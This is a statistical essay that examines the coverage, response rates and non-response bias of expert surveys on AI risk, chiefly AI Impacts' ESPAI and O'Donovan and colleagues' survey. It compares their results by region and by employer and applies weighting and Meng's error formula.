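The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* relied least on a fixed list. It emailed experts from its own database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. It also let people nominate themselves through a public form and approached others through professional networks.

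Invitations could be tracked for people found through the database or nominated by colleagues. Of these 826 people, 163 completed the survey (20%). The other 109 or so of the 272 participants came through the public form or professional networks. No response rate can be calculated for them because nobody knows how many people saw the form and closed it.

This kind of recruitment makes sense when experts are few and scattered. But people tend to nominate colleagues they know, often in their own country, so a panel that begins in North America and Europe is likely to recruit more people there. The organisers warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts.

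### Comparing response rates

AI Impacts compares response rates of 15% for ESPAI and 4% for the survey by O'Donovan's team, but the two figures count replies at different stages. Comparing replies at the same stage is fairer.

| Survey | Invited | Started or replied | Finished | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | 20,066 | 16% | 13% | 13% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 7.6% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
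| Zhang and colleagues | 2,652 | 20% | – | 11% |
| Delphi study, tracked invitations only | 826 | – | 20% | – |

The percentages in the table are shares of everyone invited, including people with dead addresses. For ESPAI, "started" means everyone who opened the questionnaire, and "analysed" means the 2,704 people whose answers Grace and colleagues used for the question on the long-run effects of HLMI.

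When both surveys are counted at the same stage, ESPAI's rate is still two to three times that of O'Donovan's team. The $50 and the extra reminders probably explain much of the difference.

O'Donovan's team excluded 1,058 people who had finished the survey, a fifth of those who finished, apparently because they had not clicked "yes" on the consent form. Zhang's team lost an even larger share, keeping forecasts from only 296 of its 524 respondents, because 214 had not answered the forecasting questions and 14 gave contradictory or unreadable answers. People who skip a question about the date of human-level AI may well think nobody can answer it, and dropping them could skew the results as much as if they had refused the survey.

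ESPAI's 15% response rate is respectable for a large survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. ESPAI got responses from a larger share of a narrow group, and O'Donovan's team from a smaller share of a much wider one. ESPAI's method is better for readers who worry that enthusiasts are more likely to answer, but those who worry about missing researchers outside the top conferences have more reason to look at O'Donovan's survey, even with its low response rate.

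### Why people refuse

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined ESPAI's 2023 invitation after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept. He thought almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion, though he liked some of the others.

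According to AI Impacts, 492 people opened the questionnaire and answered nothing. They could have seen at most three pages of questions before the software required an answer, and human extinction came up only on the third. So at most 492 people, fewer than 3% of those with working addresses, can have read the questions and left without answering any. This is fairly strong evidence against the charge that sceptics left in large numbers after seeing what the survey was about.

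The survey doesn't cover people who knew what to expect and never opened it. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", but it linked to earlier rounds and showed the organisers' affiliations. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in 2023 and told Scientific American that he regretted it. Researchers like him may delete the next invitation unread. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of invited people who replied fell from about 14% to 10%. Growing familiarity with the survey could be one cause, although people may also have been tired of a questionnaire they had filled in before.

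In 2022, AI Impacts tested whether its reputation affected who responded to its survey. It sent invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. Response rates hardly changed, but AI Impacts acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment. A logo could also attract twenty worried researchers and put off twenty sceptical ones, which would change the results but not the response rate. To rule this out, AI Impacts would have to compare the survey answers from people who received each version of the invitation.

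In the 2024 round, AI Impacts included a link in the invitation where people who didn't want to take part could briefly explain why, and twelve did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. They mentioned advocacy for slowing AI progress, and long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". AI Impacts thinks this could mean that around 10% of non-respondents have similar motives, but doubts it. Even if the twelve were typical of people who refuse, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to nearly half, and people who explain a refusal probably aren't typical.

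AI Impacts says that people whose job is to reduce existential risk are often keen to take part, and that a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. It argues that this group is too small to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and many of those will not work on safety.

Most people probably decline for more ordinary reasons than this. Mitchell, who also received the invitation, told Scientific American that she generally doesn't reply when strangers email to ask her to do more work. She guessed that survey respondents are therefore more often junior people, who have fewer emails to answer, and people who want their voices heard. The low reply rate among highly cited researchers fits her guess about junior people. Declining for lack of time can still reflect a person's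 views, however. AI Impacts notes that someone who says they are too busy might have found the time if they had been more concerned.

Dietterich, Mitchell and van Erven all spoke to an American magazine, in English. Nobody has published a comparable account from a researcher in China or Africa who received an invitation and ignored it. The language, the payment rules or never having heard of AI Impacts may have put off some researchers there. ESPAI also asked some respondents how worried they were about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, which is a delicate question in some countries. These explanations are conjecture, and each would call for a different remedy.

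There is equally little evidence on company rules. Industry researchers may reply less because their employers forbid them to answer outside surveys or require permission first, but Grace and colleagues measured the low reply rate, not its cause. Mitchell works for a company, but the reason she gave was her own habit. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is among the 2023 participants who agreed to let AI Impacts print their names, so a strict ban there seems unlikely, though one person's participation is weak evidence about policy.

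Heavy workloads, old university addresses and a reward that means little to someone on a large salary could all produce the same low response rate as a company ban on taking part. Researchers could test for a ban by comparing companies, because a ban would remove nearly everyone at a particular company, whereas busy schedules would reduce replies from all of them. AI Impacts knows whom it invited and could count the replies by company, but Grace and colleagues give only the figure for industry as a whole.

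## Do answers differ by region or by employer?

Leaving some researchers out of a survey makes the result wrong only if they would have answered differently from those included. In the invented field, if the 400 people outside the conferences had been as worried as the conference authors, surveying only the authors would have given the correct figure of 50%.

The best test would be to put the same questions to the people the surveys missed. Most of the evidence is less direct. Survey organisers group respondents by employer or by where they took their first degree, then compare the groups. This covers only people who were on the survey's list and chose to reply. If engineers at Chinese companies think differently from Chinese professors who publish at NeurIPS, asking the professors will not reveal it.

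### Asia and North America in 2016

In the first round of ESPAI, in May and June 2016, respondents educated in Asia forecast HLMI 44 years earlier than those educated in North America. Respondents as a whole gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Those with a first degree from Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years (2046), and those with one from North America within 74 years (2090). The gap was wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

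These dates come from an average of respondents' forecasts, not from a typical respondent's answer. Each person gave three points, such as the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. Each date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

When a group is divided, a few people can greatly change the date at which its average probability reaches 50%. Suppose 51 of 100 people are sure that HLMI will arrive in 30 years, and 49 are sure that it will take 200. The average reaches 50% after 30 years, but if two of the 51 join the 49, it takes 200 years. Real answers are less extreme, so real dates move less, but a 44-year gap between two groups does not mean that their typical members are 44 years apart.

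Individual answers did differ by region. Grace and colleagues also compared each respondent's 50% date, adjusting for gender, citations, seniority and question wording. Taken at face value, the result is that respondents educated in North America expected HLMI to be nearly three times as far away as those educated in Asia did, and those educated in Europe expected it to be about 1.7 times as far away. The North American gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also can't be due to Asian respondents being earlier in their careers, because the comparison adjusts for seniority.

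The regional groups were small. The paper lists 259 responses to the HLMI question, so if the regional shares were the same for this question, about 80 came from people educated in Asia and 65 from people educated in North America.

Some respondents instead forecast when machines could do particular jobs. This table shows how many years after 2016 each group expected it to take to reach a 50% chance that a job could be automated.

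| Job | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| Every job | 104 | 131 | 169 |

People educated in Asia gave the earliest date in every row except AI researchers, where people educated in Europe gave a date almost 30 years earlier. The Asian and North American dates for truck drivers were nearly the same. The widest gap was for the automation of every job, the vaguest and most distant of the five. Only 97 people are listed as answering that question, so each regional figure probably rests on about 30 answers, and differences of a few years are not meaningful.

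In 2016, answers varied much more by region than by field of research. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, put almost the same question about HLMI to a different set of experts in 2017. The median date was 2061 for his AI experts and 2065 for his roboticists, compared with 2057 for ESPAI's machine-learning researchers. Grace and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that their result would hold outside machine learning. But it was not evidence that the result would hold across regions, and their own regional figures suggested that it might not.

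### Asia and everyone else in 2023

According to Grace and colleagues, people with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with first degrees from North America in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023, the Asian-educated group's forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI 11 years earlier than the forecast of all other respondents combined.

The 44-year and 11-year gaps are not directly comparable. The first is between Asia and North America alone, while the second is between Asia and all other regions combined, including Europe. In 2016, European forecasts fell between those of Asia and North America. The forecast for all respondents also fell from 45 years to 24 over the same period, which left less room for groups to differ.

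Region influences the forecast date for HLMI, but it was not a dominant influence in 2023. The 11-year gap between regions is smaller than the gap ESPAI produced by changing the form of its question. ESPAI randomly gave each respondent one of two versions. Half named the years in which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and their combined answer put an even chance 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within certain numbers of years, and their combined answer put an even chance 34 years away. The forecast also moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

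### Extinction and the long run

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, respondents with first degrees from Asia gave a median probability of 10% that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", compared with 5% for those with first degrees from North America or Europe.

One median is double the other, but the difference in opinion may be fairly small. People favour round numbers when estimating such probabilities, so a median tends to be 5% or 10%, and a few different answers can move it from one to the other. ESPAI's results show this. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in three ways, and each respondent saw only one version. The median was 5% for the general version and 10% for the version about humans being unable to control advanced AI, but the means were only about three points apart, at 16.2% and 19.4%.

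Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general version of the question doubled, but the mean rose by only two points, to 18.3%, according to Portfolio. When AI Impacts pooled the three versions in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the pooled median only just reached 10%.

The regional figures are all medians, so they don't show how far apart the groups were on average. Grace and colleagues also do not say which of the three versions these figures come from, or whether they combined the versions.

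Answers to the question about HLMI's long-run effects follow a different pattern. The table gives the median percentage for each of the question's five categories. The medians need not add up to 100.

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in Asia | 15 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| First degree in North America | 10 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
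| First degree elsewhere | 10 | 25 | 20 | 17.5 | 5 |
| Works in academia | 10 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Works in industry | 12.75 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The median probability given to "extremely bad" was 5% in every group. People educated in Asia were a little more hopeful than the rest, giving more probability to both good outcomes and less to "on balance bad".

The Asian-educated group was the most optimistic about the long run but also gave the highest probability of extinction or disempowerment. Its two medians are hard to reconcile by logic alone. The extinction question does not assume that HLMI will ever exist, so a consistent person should usually give it the same probability as the question that does, or a lower one, unless they think less capable AI could destroy humanity first.

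The wording suggests some explanations. The extinction question also covers disempowerment, and a person who expects machines to take over most decisions and make them well might count that as disempowerment but not as an extremely bad outcome. Respondents can also give any number for the extinction question, whereas in the long-run question they divide 100% among five categories, which may lower the figure for the worst one. Neither explanation accounts for why answers to the two questions diverged only for people educated in Asia, and Grace and colleagues do not offer a reason.

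People with first degrees from Asia gave the same median as everyone else on one extinction question and a higher median on the other. These figures therefore don't support the criticism that ESPAI exaggerates fear of extinction by underrepresenting Asia.

Such breakdowns warrant some caution because the appendix that contains them is not fully consistent. In one table, 71% of respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%. In the next table, the median for people who had "thought more" is 5% for the same outcomes. Unless the tables define the group differently, they cannot both be right, because a group in which 71% of people answer above 10% must have a median above 10%.

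Portfolio reports the 2024 figures for all respondents together, so they do not show whether the regional differences lasted another year. However, the 10% that set people educated in Asia apart in 2023 had become the median for all respondents to the general question within a year.

### Asian graduates and researchers in Asia

All of ESPAI's regional comparisons group respondents by where they earned their first degree, and Grace and colleagues warned in 2016 that many of their Asian respondents studied or worked outside Asia.

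This matters because emigrants are not a random sample of the people they grew up with. A student who leaves Beijing for a doctorate in California may have been more excited about AI than classmates who took jobs at a bank, which would lead the student to forecast earlier dates for HLMI. Once in California, the student will probably hear more talk of extinction than the classmates. Someone who stayed may work on a product for a Chinese company, with different colleagues and different news. The Asian median of 10% could reflect upbringing, the decision to leave or life after leaving, and it would be evidence about researchers in China only if it reflects upbringing.

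Exposure to the subject may play some part in the regional difference. On the extinction question, Grace and colleagues found a median of 9% among people who had thought a lot about it and 5% among people who had thought little, almost the same gap as between Asia and the West. If people educated in Asia had thought about it more, the regional difference might disappear after controlling for that. The paper doesn't break down answers by both traits together, so readers can't check this from its tables.

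AI Impacts could check part of this without a new survey, because it has already matched some respondents' answers to public information such as region. If the ratio in Dreksler's survey held for ESPAI, about 230 of the 624 Asian-educated people who gave dates for HLMI in 2023 would have been living in Asia and about 390 elsewhere. Comparing the two groups would show whether people who stayed in Asia or returned expect HLMI as early as those who left. Both groups would still include only authors at six international venues.

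A second problem is that ESPAI's "Asia" combines many countries. In 2016 the Chinese figure (28 years) was close to the Asian one (30 years), as one would expect if Chinese respondents made up much of the group. An Indian or Japanese figure could have been quite different without noticeably changing the Asian one.

Surveys conducted inside China avoid the problem of emigrants. One, by Zeng and Sun, asked whether strong AI (loosely, machines with general, human-like intelligence) can and should be developed. Its results aren't directly comparable with ESPAI's because the questions are different. A person can think that strong AI is possible and worth building and still give it a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster. ESPAI's Asian-educated respondents seem to have held roughly that combination of views, and they would have counted as supporters in a survey that asked only whether strong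 AI can and should be developed.

A comparison between countries needs the same kind of respondents in each. Students, members of the public and authors at leading conferences may answer differently even within one country, so comparing one group in China with a different group in the United States would mix the effects of nationality and occupation.

### Africa, Latin America and South Asia

ESPAI provides almost no evidence about opinion in Africa, South America and Oceania. When Grace and colleagues compared individual forecasts from the 2016 round, they put these regions in a single category for people educated outside Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America. About six respondents fell into it, too few for the breakdown to mean much.

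Researchers in this category were estimated to expect HLMI slightly sooner than those educated in Asia, but the uncertainty range runs from about a quarter of the Asian waiting time to well over twice as long. If the Asian wait was 30 years, the range would be about seven years to more than 70. African and South American researchers could therefore expect HLMI sooner than any other group in the survey, or about as late as the North Americans.

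The corresponding group in 2023 was larger but still too small to give separate figures for Africa and Latin America. ESPAI counts researchers from South Asia under "Asia".

The survey by O'Donovan's team has far more respondents to compare. Ignoring any bias from who chose to reply, it could estimate the share of researchers in China who agree with a statement to within about five percentage points, and the share in all low- and middle-income countries to within about four. Rare opinions would be harder to compare. If 3% of the Chinese respondents put existential risk first, as in the whole sample, that would be about ten people.

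In their paper, though, O'Donovan and colleagues compare countries only once. They checked whether researchers based in Britain differed markedly from the rest on any major issue, and found no substantial divergence. This was the right check for their purpose, which was to compare their results with polls of the British public. But it is weak evidence about the missing regions, because Britain is a rich English-speaking country that already supplies more of the respondents than China does.

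Their survey also comes closest to asking what people in different places worry about, rather than how likely they think a particular disaster is. A researcher in Nairobi and one in Boston might both put the chance of extinction at 5%, but the one in Nairobi might think job losses, or foreign companies controlling the technology, deserve far more attention. So two regions can have identical medians in ESPAI and disagree about what governments should do first.

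### Universities and companies

Industry researchers were less likely than academics to answer ESPAI in 2023, but those who did gave similar answers. Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% on the extinction question for both groups. Both groups also gave 5% to "extremely bad" long-run effects of HLMI. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, giving 30% to "on balance good" compared with 25% among academics.

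Grace and colleagues also tested whether the traits they had looked up, including employer, were linked to respondents' views on when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out. Most had no statistically significant link. The exceptions they name are women, who expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, and people educated in Asia. The team had these details for only 369 respondents, so the tests will have missed small differences.

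Senior researchers are another group who seldom reply, and their answers were also close to the average. Of all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 59% of those with 1,000 or more citations and 56.3% of those with 10,000 or more. The share was 48% among those with at least 20 years in their field. That is about ten points lower than the overall share, a larger gap than any the paper reports between academia and industry.

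This is moderately good evidence that the low reply rate from companies did not distort the 5%. It would be stronger if we knew that the industry researchers who replied were like those who did not. Industry researchers who answer a long questionnaire from strangers may be unusually academic in outlook, and would then tend to agree with academics.

O'Donovan and colleagues expected employers to matter more, because universities, firms and public bodies give researchers different incentives, but they found only a few differences. People in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. When asked to name their biggest worry, 7% of people in firms mentioned hype and 9% mentioned jobs, compared with 4% and 7% of people in universities and research organisations. Hardly anyone in a firm named the environmental impact of AI, but 2% of the university and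 research group did.

Academia and industry gave similar answers on most other points. Similar shares agreed that most people do not understand the risks of AI and that computer scientists are the best people to understand them. In academia, 47% said that companies should train models only on text and images whose creators have given explicit permission, compared with 43% in industry, but the difference was not significant. The paper does not mention any difference between the sectors in how many people put existential risk first.

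Some of the small differences may be due to chance. O'Donovan's team had about 50 categories of worry and five ways of dividing the respondents, which allows some 250 comparisons. Testing them all at the 5% significance level could produce about a dozen false positives by chance. The team ran only a selection, and the results on hype and the environment are too strong to be explained this way. The two-point difference on jobs is weaker, and the paper gives no significance figure for it.

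People in firms are more likely to think that the public is too anxious about AI, and more likely to complain about hype. Both would follow from a view that AI is less dramatic than its reputation suggests. But 93% of them named something other than hype, so this is a tendency rather than a general view among them.

Researchers' beliefs about AI seem to divide them more than their employers do. O'Donovan's team asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, without defining the term, and 51% agreed. Among people who disagreed, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who agreed. For existential risk and alignment (making AI pursue the goals that people intend), the figures were 1% of those who disagreed and 5% of those who agreed. A survey with the right number of company staff could still be very inaccurate if it included too many people who think general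 intelligence is inevitable.

### Frontier labs

None of these comparisons isolates the views of people at frontier labs, because "industry" in a survey means anyone who works for a business. It includes people who build fraud detectors for a bank or analyse scans for a medical start-up, as well as those who train the most capable models at a handful of companies.

Staff at frontier labs could plausibly be more or less worried than others in industry. They see new models before release and may be the first to notice alarming behaviour. Some took the job because they thought AI was dangerous and wanted to make it safer. Others joined because they thought it would do great good, and many own shares that gain value if the public is relaxed about the risks. These influences probably differ between a safety team and a sales team at the same company.

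A median for all of industry would reveal little about the views of frontier lab staff, even if those views were extreme. Suppose 300 people from industry answer a survey, and all 30 who work at frontier labs put the risk of extinction at 50%. Adding their answers to the other 270 moves the median only 15 places up the ranked list. If dozens of people answered exactly 5%, the median will often stay at 5%.

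Other evidence about frontier labs comes from people who chose to speak, such as the staff Palisade Research interviewed. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, so concern about AI inside the companies extends well beyond a few dissidents or former employees.

The signatures do not show what share of employees are concerned. That share depends on how many people could have signed, and so on which companies and jobs count. If the companies employed 10,000 people in total, 1,000 signatures would be 10% of the staff, and if they employed 50,000 it would be 2%. The signers may also include lawyers and recruiters, so the signatures cannot be read as the opinions of 1,000 researchers.

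Even with the right total, the share who signed would differ from the share who agree. Some people will have agreed with the letter but not signed it because they feared annoying an employer or disliked a particular sentence. Others may never have seen it. If every signature is genuine and sincere, the count is a minimum for the number who agree, and the true number could be many times higher.

The letter also doesn't show how many employees disagree with it, because only people who agree sign. ESPAI has gaps, but it collected replies from people who put the risk at zero as well as from people who put it at 50%, so it can report a median. Nor does a signature show how likely the signatory thinks a catastrophe is. Two people could sign the same letter, one because they think the risk is 1% and that this is far too high, and the other because they think it is 50%.

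## How far could the missing respondents change the results?

In ESPAI's 2023 round, 38% of respondents to the question on HLMI's long-run effects gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. We call these people "worried" and the rest "unworried", though someone who answered 9% may also be worried. Grace and colleagues received 2,704 answers to this question, so if the respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, the 38% would be accurate to within about two percentage points. They are not a random sample, and the missing researchers could shift the figure by far more than that. Nobody knows what those researchers think, but we can calculate how different their answers would have to be to change the 38% by a given amount.

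### Researchers who were never invited

Coverage error has a simple formula:

coverage error = share of the population left out × difference in views between those on the list and those left out

In the invented field from earlier, the conference list leaves out 40% of researchers, and the listed and unlisted researchers differ by 25 points. The error is 40% of 25 points, or ten points.

Both inputs are unknown for ESPAI, but the lists give a rough idea of the first, the share of researchers left out. AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names in 2023, and O'Donovan's team collected 165,226. If the longer list were the whole field and included everyone on the shorter one, ESPAI would have left out 87% of researchers. The real share could be higher, because neither list is a census, or lower, because some people on the longer list only use AI as a tool.

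Suppose 28% of the left-out researchers are worried, compared with 38% of ESPAI's respondents. With 87% of the field left out, the error is 8.7 points and the true figure is about 29%. If only half the field were left out, the error would be five points. The error cannot exceed the difference in views between the two groups, but it comes close when a list omits most of the field.

Ten points is a reasonable difference to try. The largest gap mentioned earlier between a group of ESPAI respondents and the average was about that size, for people with at least 20 years in their field. But everyone in that comparison had published at the same six venues, and people outside those venues may differ from them by more.

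### The worst case for non-response

The researchers who were invited but didn't reply are a separate problem. AI Impacts had 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 replies, which leaves 15,681 people whose views are unknown. If 38% of those who replied were worried, that is about 1,056 people.

The true share of worried people among those invited could be anywhere from 5.7% (1,056 out of 18,459), if none of the 15,681 missing respondents is worried, to 90.7%, if all of them are.

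This range is logically correct, because there are no answers from the people who didn't reply to rule out either extreme. But the lower figure requires that every worried author replied, while nine in ten of the unworried ones ignored five emails and an offer of $50. The upper figure requires that the thousands of authors who didn't reply all agreed on a question that deeply divided the respondents.

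The range is also too wide to use. Its width equals the share of people who didn't reply, here 85 points, whatever the question was. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from 4.3% of the people they invited, so their finding that 3% put existential risk first would become a range from 0.1% to 95.8%. Even a survey with a 60% response rate would have a range 40 points wide. The worst case is even less informative for the median, because when most people haven't replied, the true median could be any number from 0% to 100%.

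If we assume nothing about how the missing respondents would have answered, the range of possible results is so wide that we would have to throw out almost every survey. Narrowing it requires assuming how much more likely worried researchers were to reply than unworried ones.

### A formula for non-response bias

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for the error that arises when the people who answer are not a random sample:

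error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of invited people who reply, σ (sigma) is the spread of answers, measured by the standard deviation, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between replying and the answer a person would give. This correlation is zero if worried and unworried people are equally likely to reply, positive if worried people reply more, and negative if they reply less. The formula is exact, so the only difficulty is finding the right values for *f*, σ and ρ.

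For the 38%, *f* is 0.15 and the square root is 2.38. Since each person is either worried or not, σ is the square root of 0.38 × 0.62, or 0.485. (Strictly, σ should be the spread among everyone invited, but this makes little difference.) If ρ is 0.05, which most researchers would call a negligible correlation, the error is 0.05 × 2.38 × 0.485, or about 5.8 percentage points. That is three times the margin of error for chance.

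Another way to express this is the *effective sample size*, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally accurate. If ρ is 0.05, AI Impacts' 2,778 replies are about as accurate as 71 random ones, which would typically miss the true figure by 5.8 points. Inviting twice as many people would not help if the same share replied and ρ stayed the same, because the formula uses the share of people who reply, not the number.

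ρ is unknown. To calculate it, AI Impacts would need answers from the people who didn't answer. If it were 0.01, the error would be only 1.2 points, and the replies would be worth about 1,800 random ones.

This table shows the correlations as reply rates, which are easier to picture. In each row, 15% of all invited authors reply and 38% of those who reply are worried.

| Worried authors who reply | Unworried authors who reply | How much likelier worried authors are to reply | True share worried | ρ | Worth this many random replies |
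|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 18% | 0.67 times | 48% | −0.08 | 25 |
| 15% | 15% | Equally likely | 38% | 0 | 2,778 |
| 18% | 14% | 1.28 times | 32% | 0.05 | 71 |
| 20% | 13% | 1.5 times | 29% | 0.08 | 25 |
| 24% | 12% | Twice | 23% | 0.14 | 8 |
| 34% | 11% | Three times | 17% | 0.24 | 3 |

A ρ of 0.05 therefore means that 18% of worried authors and 14% of the others replied. Such a gap could easily arise, and AI Impacts could not detect it from the replies alone.

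The effect of missing respondents also depends on how much researchers disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers who answered ESPAI's general extinction question in 2023 gave answers from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 23 points, so a ρ of 0.05 would make the mean answer of 16.2% wrong by about 2.7 points. AI models' answers to the same question had a standard deviation of only 4.6 points. If researchers agreed that closely, the same correlation would shift their mean by about half a point.

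### What weighting can repair

Weighting can correct for differences in reply rates between groups if the surveyor knows the rates. Industry researchers replied to ESPAI at 61% of the average rate, so each one who replied should count 1/0.61 = 1.64 times. People in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and should count 1.19 times. Everyone else counts slightly less than once, so the total stays the same.

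Grace and colleagues don't report what share of each group was worried, so any estimate of the effect on the 38% depends on assumptions. Suppose that a fifth of respondents work in industry, and that 30% of them are worried, compared with 40% of the rest, which gives 38% overall. If weighting raises industry researchers to a third of the total, the result falls to 36.7%. If the gap between the two groups were 20 points instead of ten, with the same 38% overall, the result would fall to 35.3%.

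The correction for Asia is smaller. If the 84% applies to people with first degrees from Asia, they should count for 46% of the total instead of 39%. Even if the worried share were ten points higher among them than among everyone else, the correction would raise the 38% by only 0.7 points.

We can't simply multiply the region weight by the employer weight for an industry researcher in Asia. That would be right only if region and employer had independent effects on replying, which we can't check because Grace and colleagues give reply rates for only one trait at a time.

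Weighting also makes a sample less precise, because some people count for more than others. The industry weights reduce precision only slightly, making the 2,778 replies as precise as about 2,500 equally weighted ones. But the loss grows quickly when a group has few members.

The survey by Dreksler and colleagues had one African resident among its 540 respondents. If Africa should make up 3% of the sample, or about 16 people, weighting has to count that one person as 16. If that person is worried, the estimate for Africa is 100% worried, and the worldwide figure is three points higher than if they are not. The weighting also reduces the effective sample size by nearly a third, from 540 to about 380, and adds only the opinion of one researcher who publishes at leading international venues and chose to respond.

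Surveyors can avoid such large weights by merging small groups, such as Africa and Latin America, but Latin American respondents' answers would then stand in for those of missing African researchers.

Weighting also assumes that the people in a group who replied are like those who didn't. Counting an industry respondent 1.64 times makes up for industry authors who didn't answer the emails only if their views are similar to those of the industry authors who did.

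### Medians

None of this can be done with the published medians, because medians can't be averaged across groups. If all five people in one group answer 5, and the five people in another answer 5, 5, 10, 10 and 10, the group medians are 5 and 10, and the median of all ten people is 5. If the first group instead answers 0, 0, 5, 50 and 50, and everyone in the second answers 10, the group medians are still 5 and 10, but the median of all ten is 10.

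This matters for the question on extinction or disempowerment, where the median was 10% among respondents with first degrees from Asia and 5% among those with first degrees from North America and Europe. Counting each respondent in the Asian group 1.19 times must give a median between the two, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it. That would require sorting the individual answers from lowest to highest and adding up their weights until they reached half the total. AI Impacts has published an anonymised file of the 2023 answers, but the calculation also needs each respondent's region.

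AI Impacts has published a reanalysis of the 2023 round, but it addresses a different problem, which is how to combine respondents' forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reworks the forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work. Grace and colleagues had averaged respondents' curves, whereas Adamczewski took the median of respondents' probabilities for each year. This median is taken across individuals, so it avoids the mistake above of averaging group medians.

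None of the four main changes Adamczewski lists is a weight for region or employer. He used the median, showed the range of opinion, fitted the curves more closely to people's answers, and pooled the question about machines doing every task with a similar one about every occupation. Together, these changes moved the date for a 50% chance from 2047 to 2073. Using the median had a large effect on the numbers, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

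The 26-year shift is probably far larger than any change from weighting by region. The Asian-educated group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so raising its share from 39% to 46% should make the overall date only about 0.8 years earlier (11 × 0.07). For the forecast dates, then, how the answers are combined matters much more than the low reply rate from Asia.

The 5% median for extremely bad outcomes is less robust than it looks, because so many people answered exactly 5%. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%. If 17.3% of people with that view replied, compared with 12.7% of everyone else, the true share would be exactly half. With any wider gap, the true median would be below 5%. For the median to reach 10%, the bias would have to be larger and run the other way, with replies from 11.4% of people who would answer at least 10% and 18.6% of the rest.

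The 2024 median of 10% is much more fragile, because only 51% of respondents gave at least 10% on the pooled extinction questions, as Portfolio reports. The true median would be below 10% if the response rate was slightly above 10.2% among people who would give at least 10% and slightly below 9.8% among everyone else. Chance alone could also have raised the median to 10%.

### The dispute over the 15%

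When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called lilly objected that few conclusions can rest on a 15% response rate. Researchers who aren't concerned about AI may not have opened the survey, lilly argued, and they would have answered differently. The commenter added that other expert surveys get higher response rates, probably without paying respondents nearly as much, and that leading medical journals won't publish surveys with low response rates. *JAMA* asks for more than 60% and the *BMJ* for more than 65%.

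Another commenter estimated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, a reported 40% would really be about 20%. The commenter thought such a large difference was implausible, since the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. Response rates differed between demographic groups by at most about 1.5 times, and a bias of that size would put the true figure between 30% and 50%.

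The arithmetic is right, as the table above shows for the 38%, but the 1.5 is a little low. If industry researchers replied at 61% of the average rate and made up between a tenth and a third of the people invited, everyone else was 1.7 to 2 times as likely to reply. More importantly, a difference in response rates between employers isn't evidence that response rates differ by opinion. Someone may ignore surveys because they have a busy job, and industry researchers who did answer had much the same views as academics. Using 1.5 for opinions is sensible but remains a guess.

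The medical journals' rule is less useful than it sounds. With a ρ of 0.05, raising the response rate from 15% to 60% would cut the error in the 38% from 5.8 points to 2.0. But a survey with a 60% response rate and a ρ of 0.15 would be about as inaccurate as ESPAI is with a ρ of 0.05. A high response rate limits the error that selective replying can cause, but it doesn't show whether there is any.

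Lilly suggested inviting a random subset of about 4,000 people and paying them $100 each. AI Impacts replied that it had tried paying $100 in 2022 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant, but received no answer.

Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, but she thinks it is highly implausible that researchers strongly motivated by existential risk produced the 5% median.

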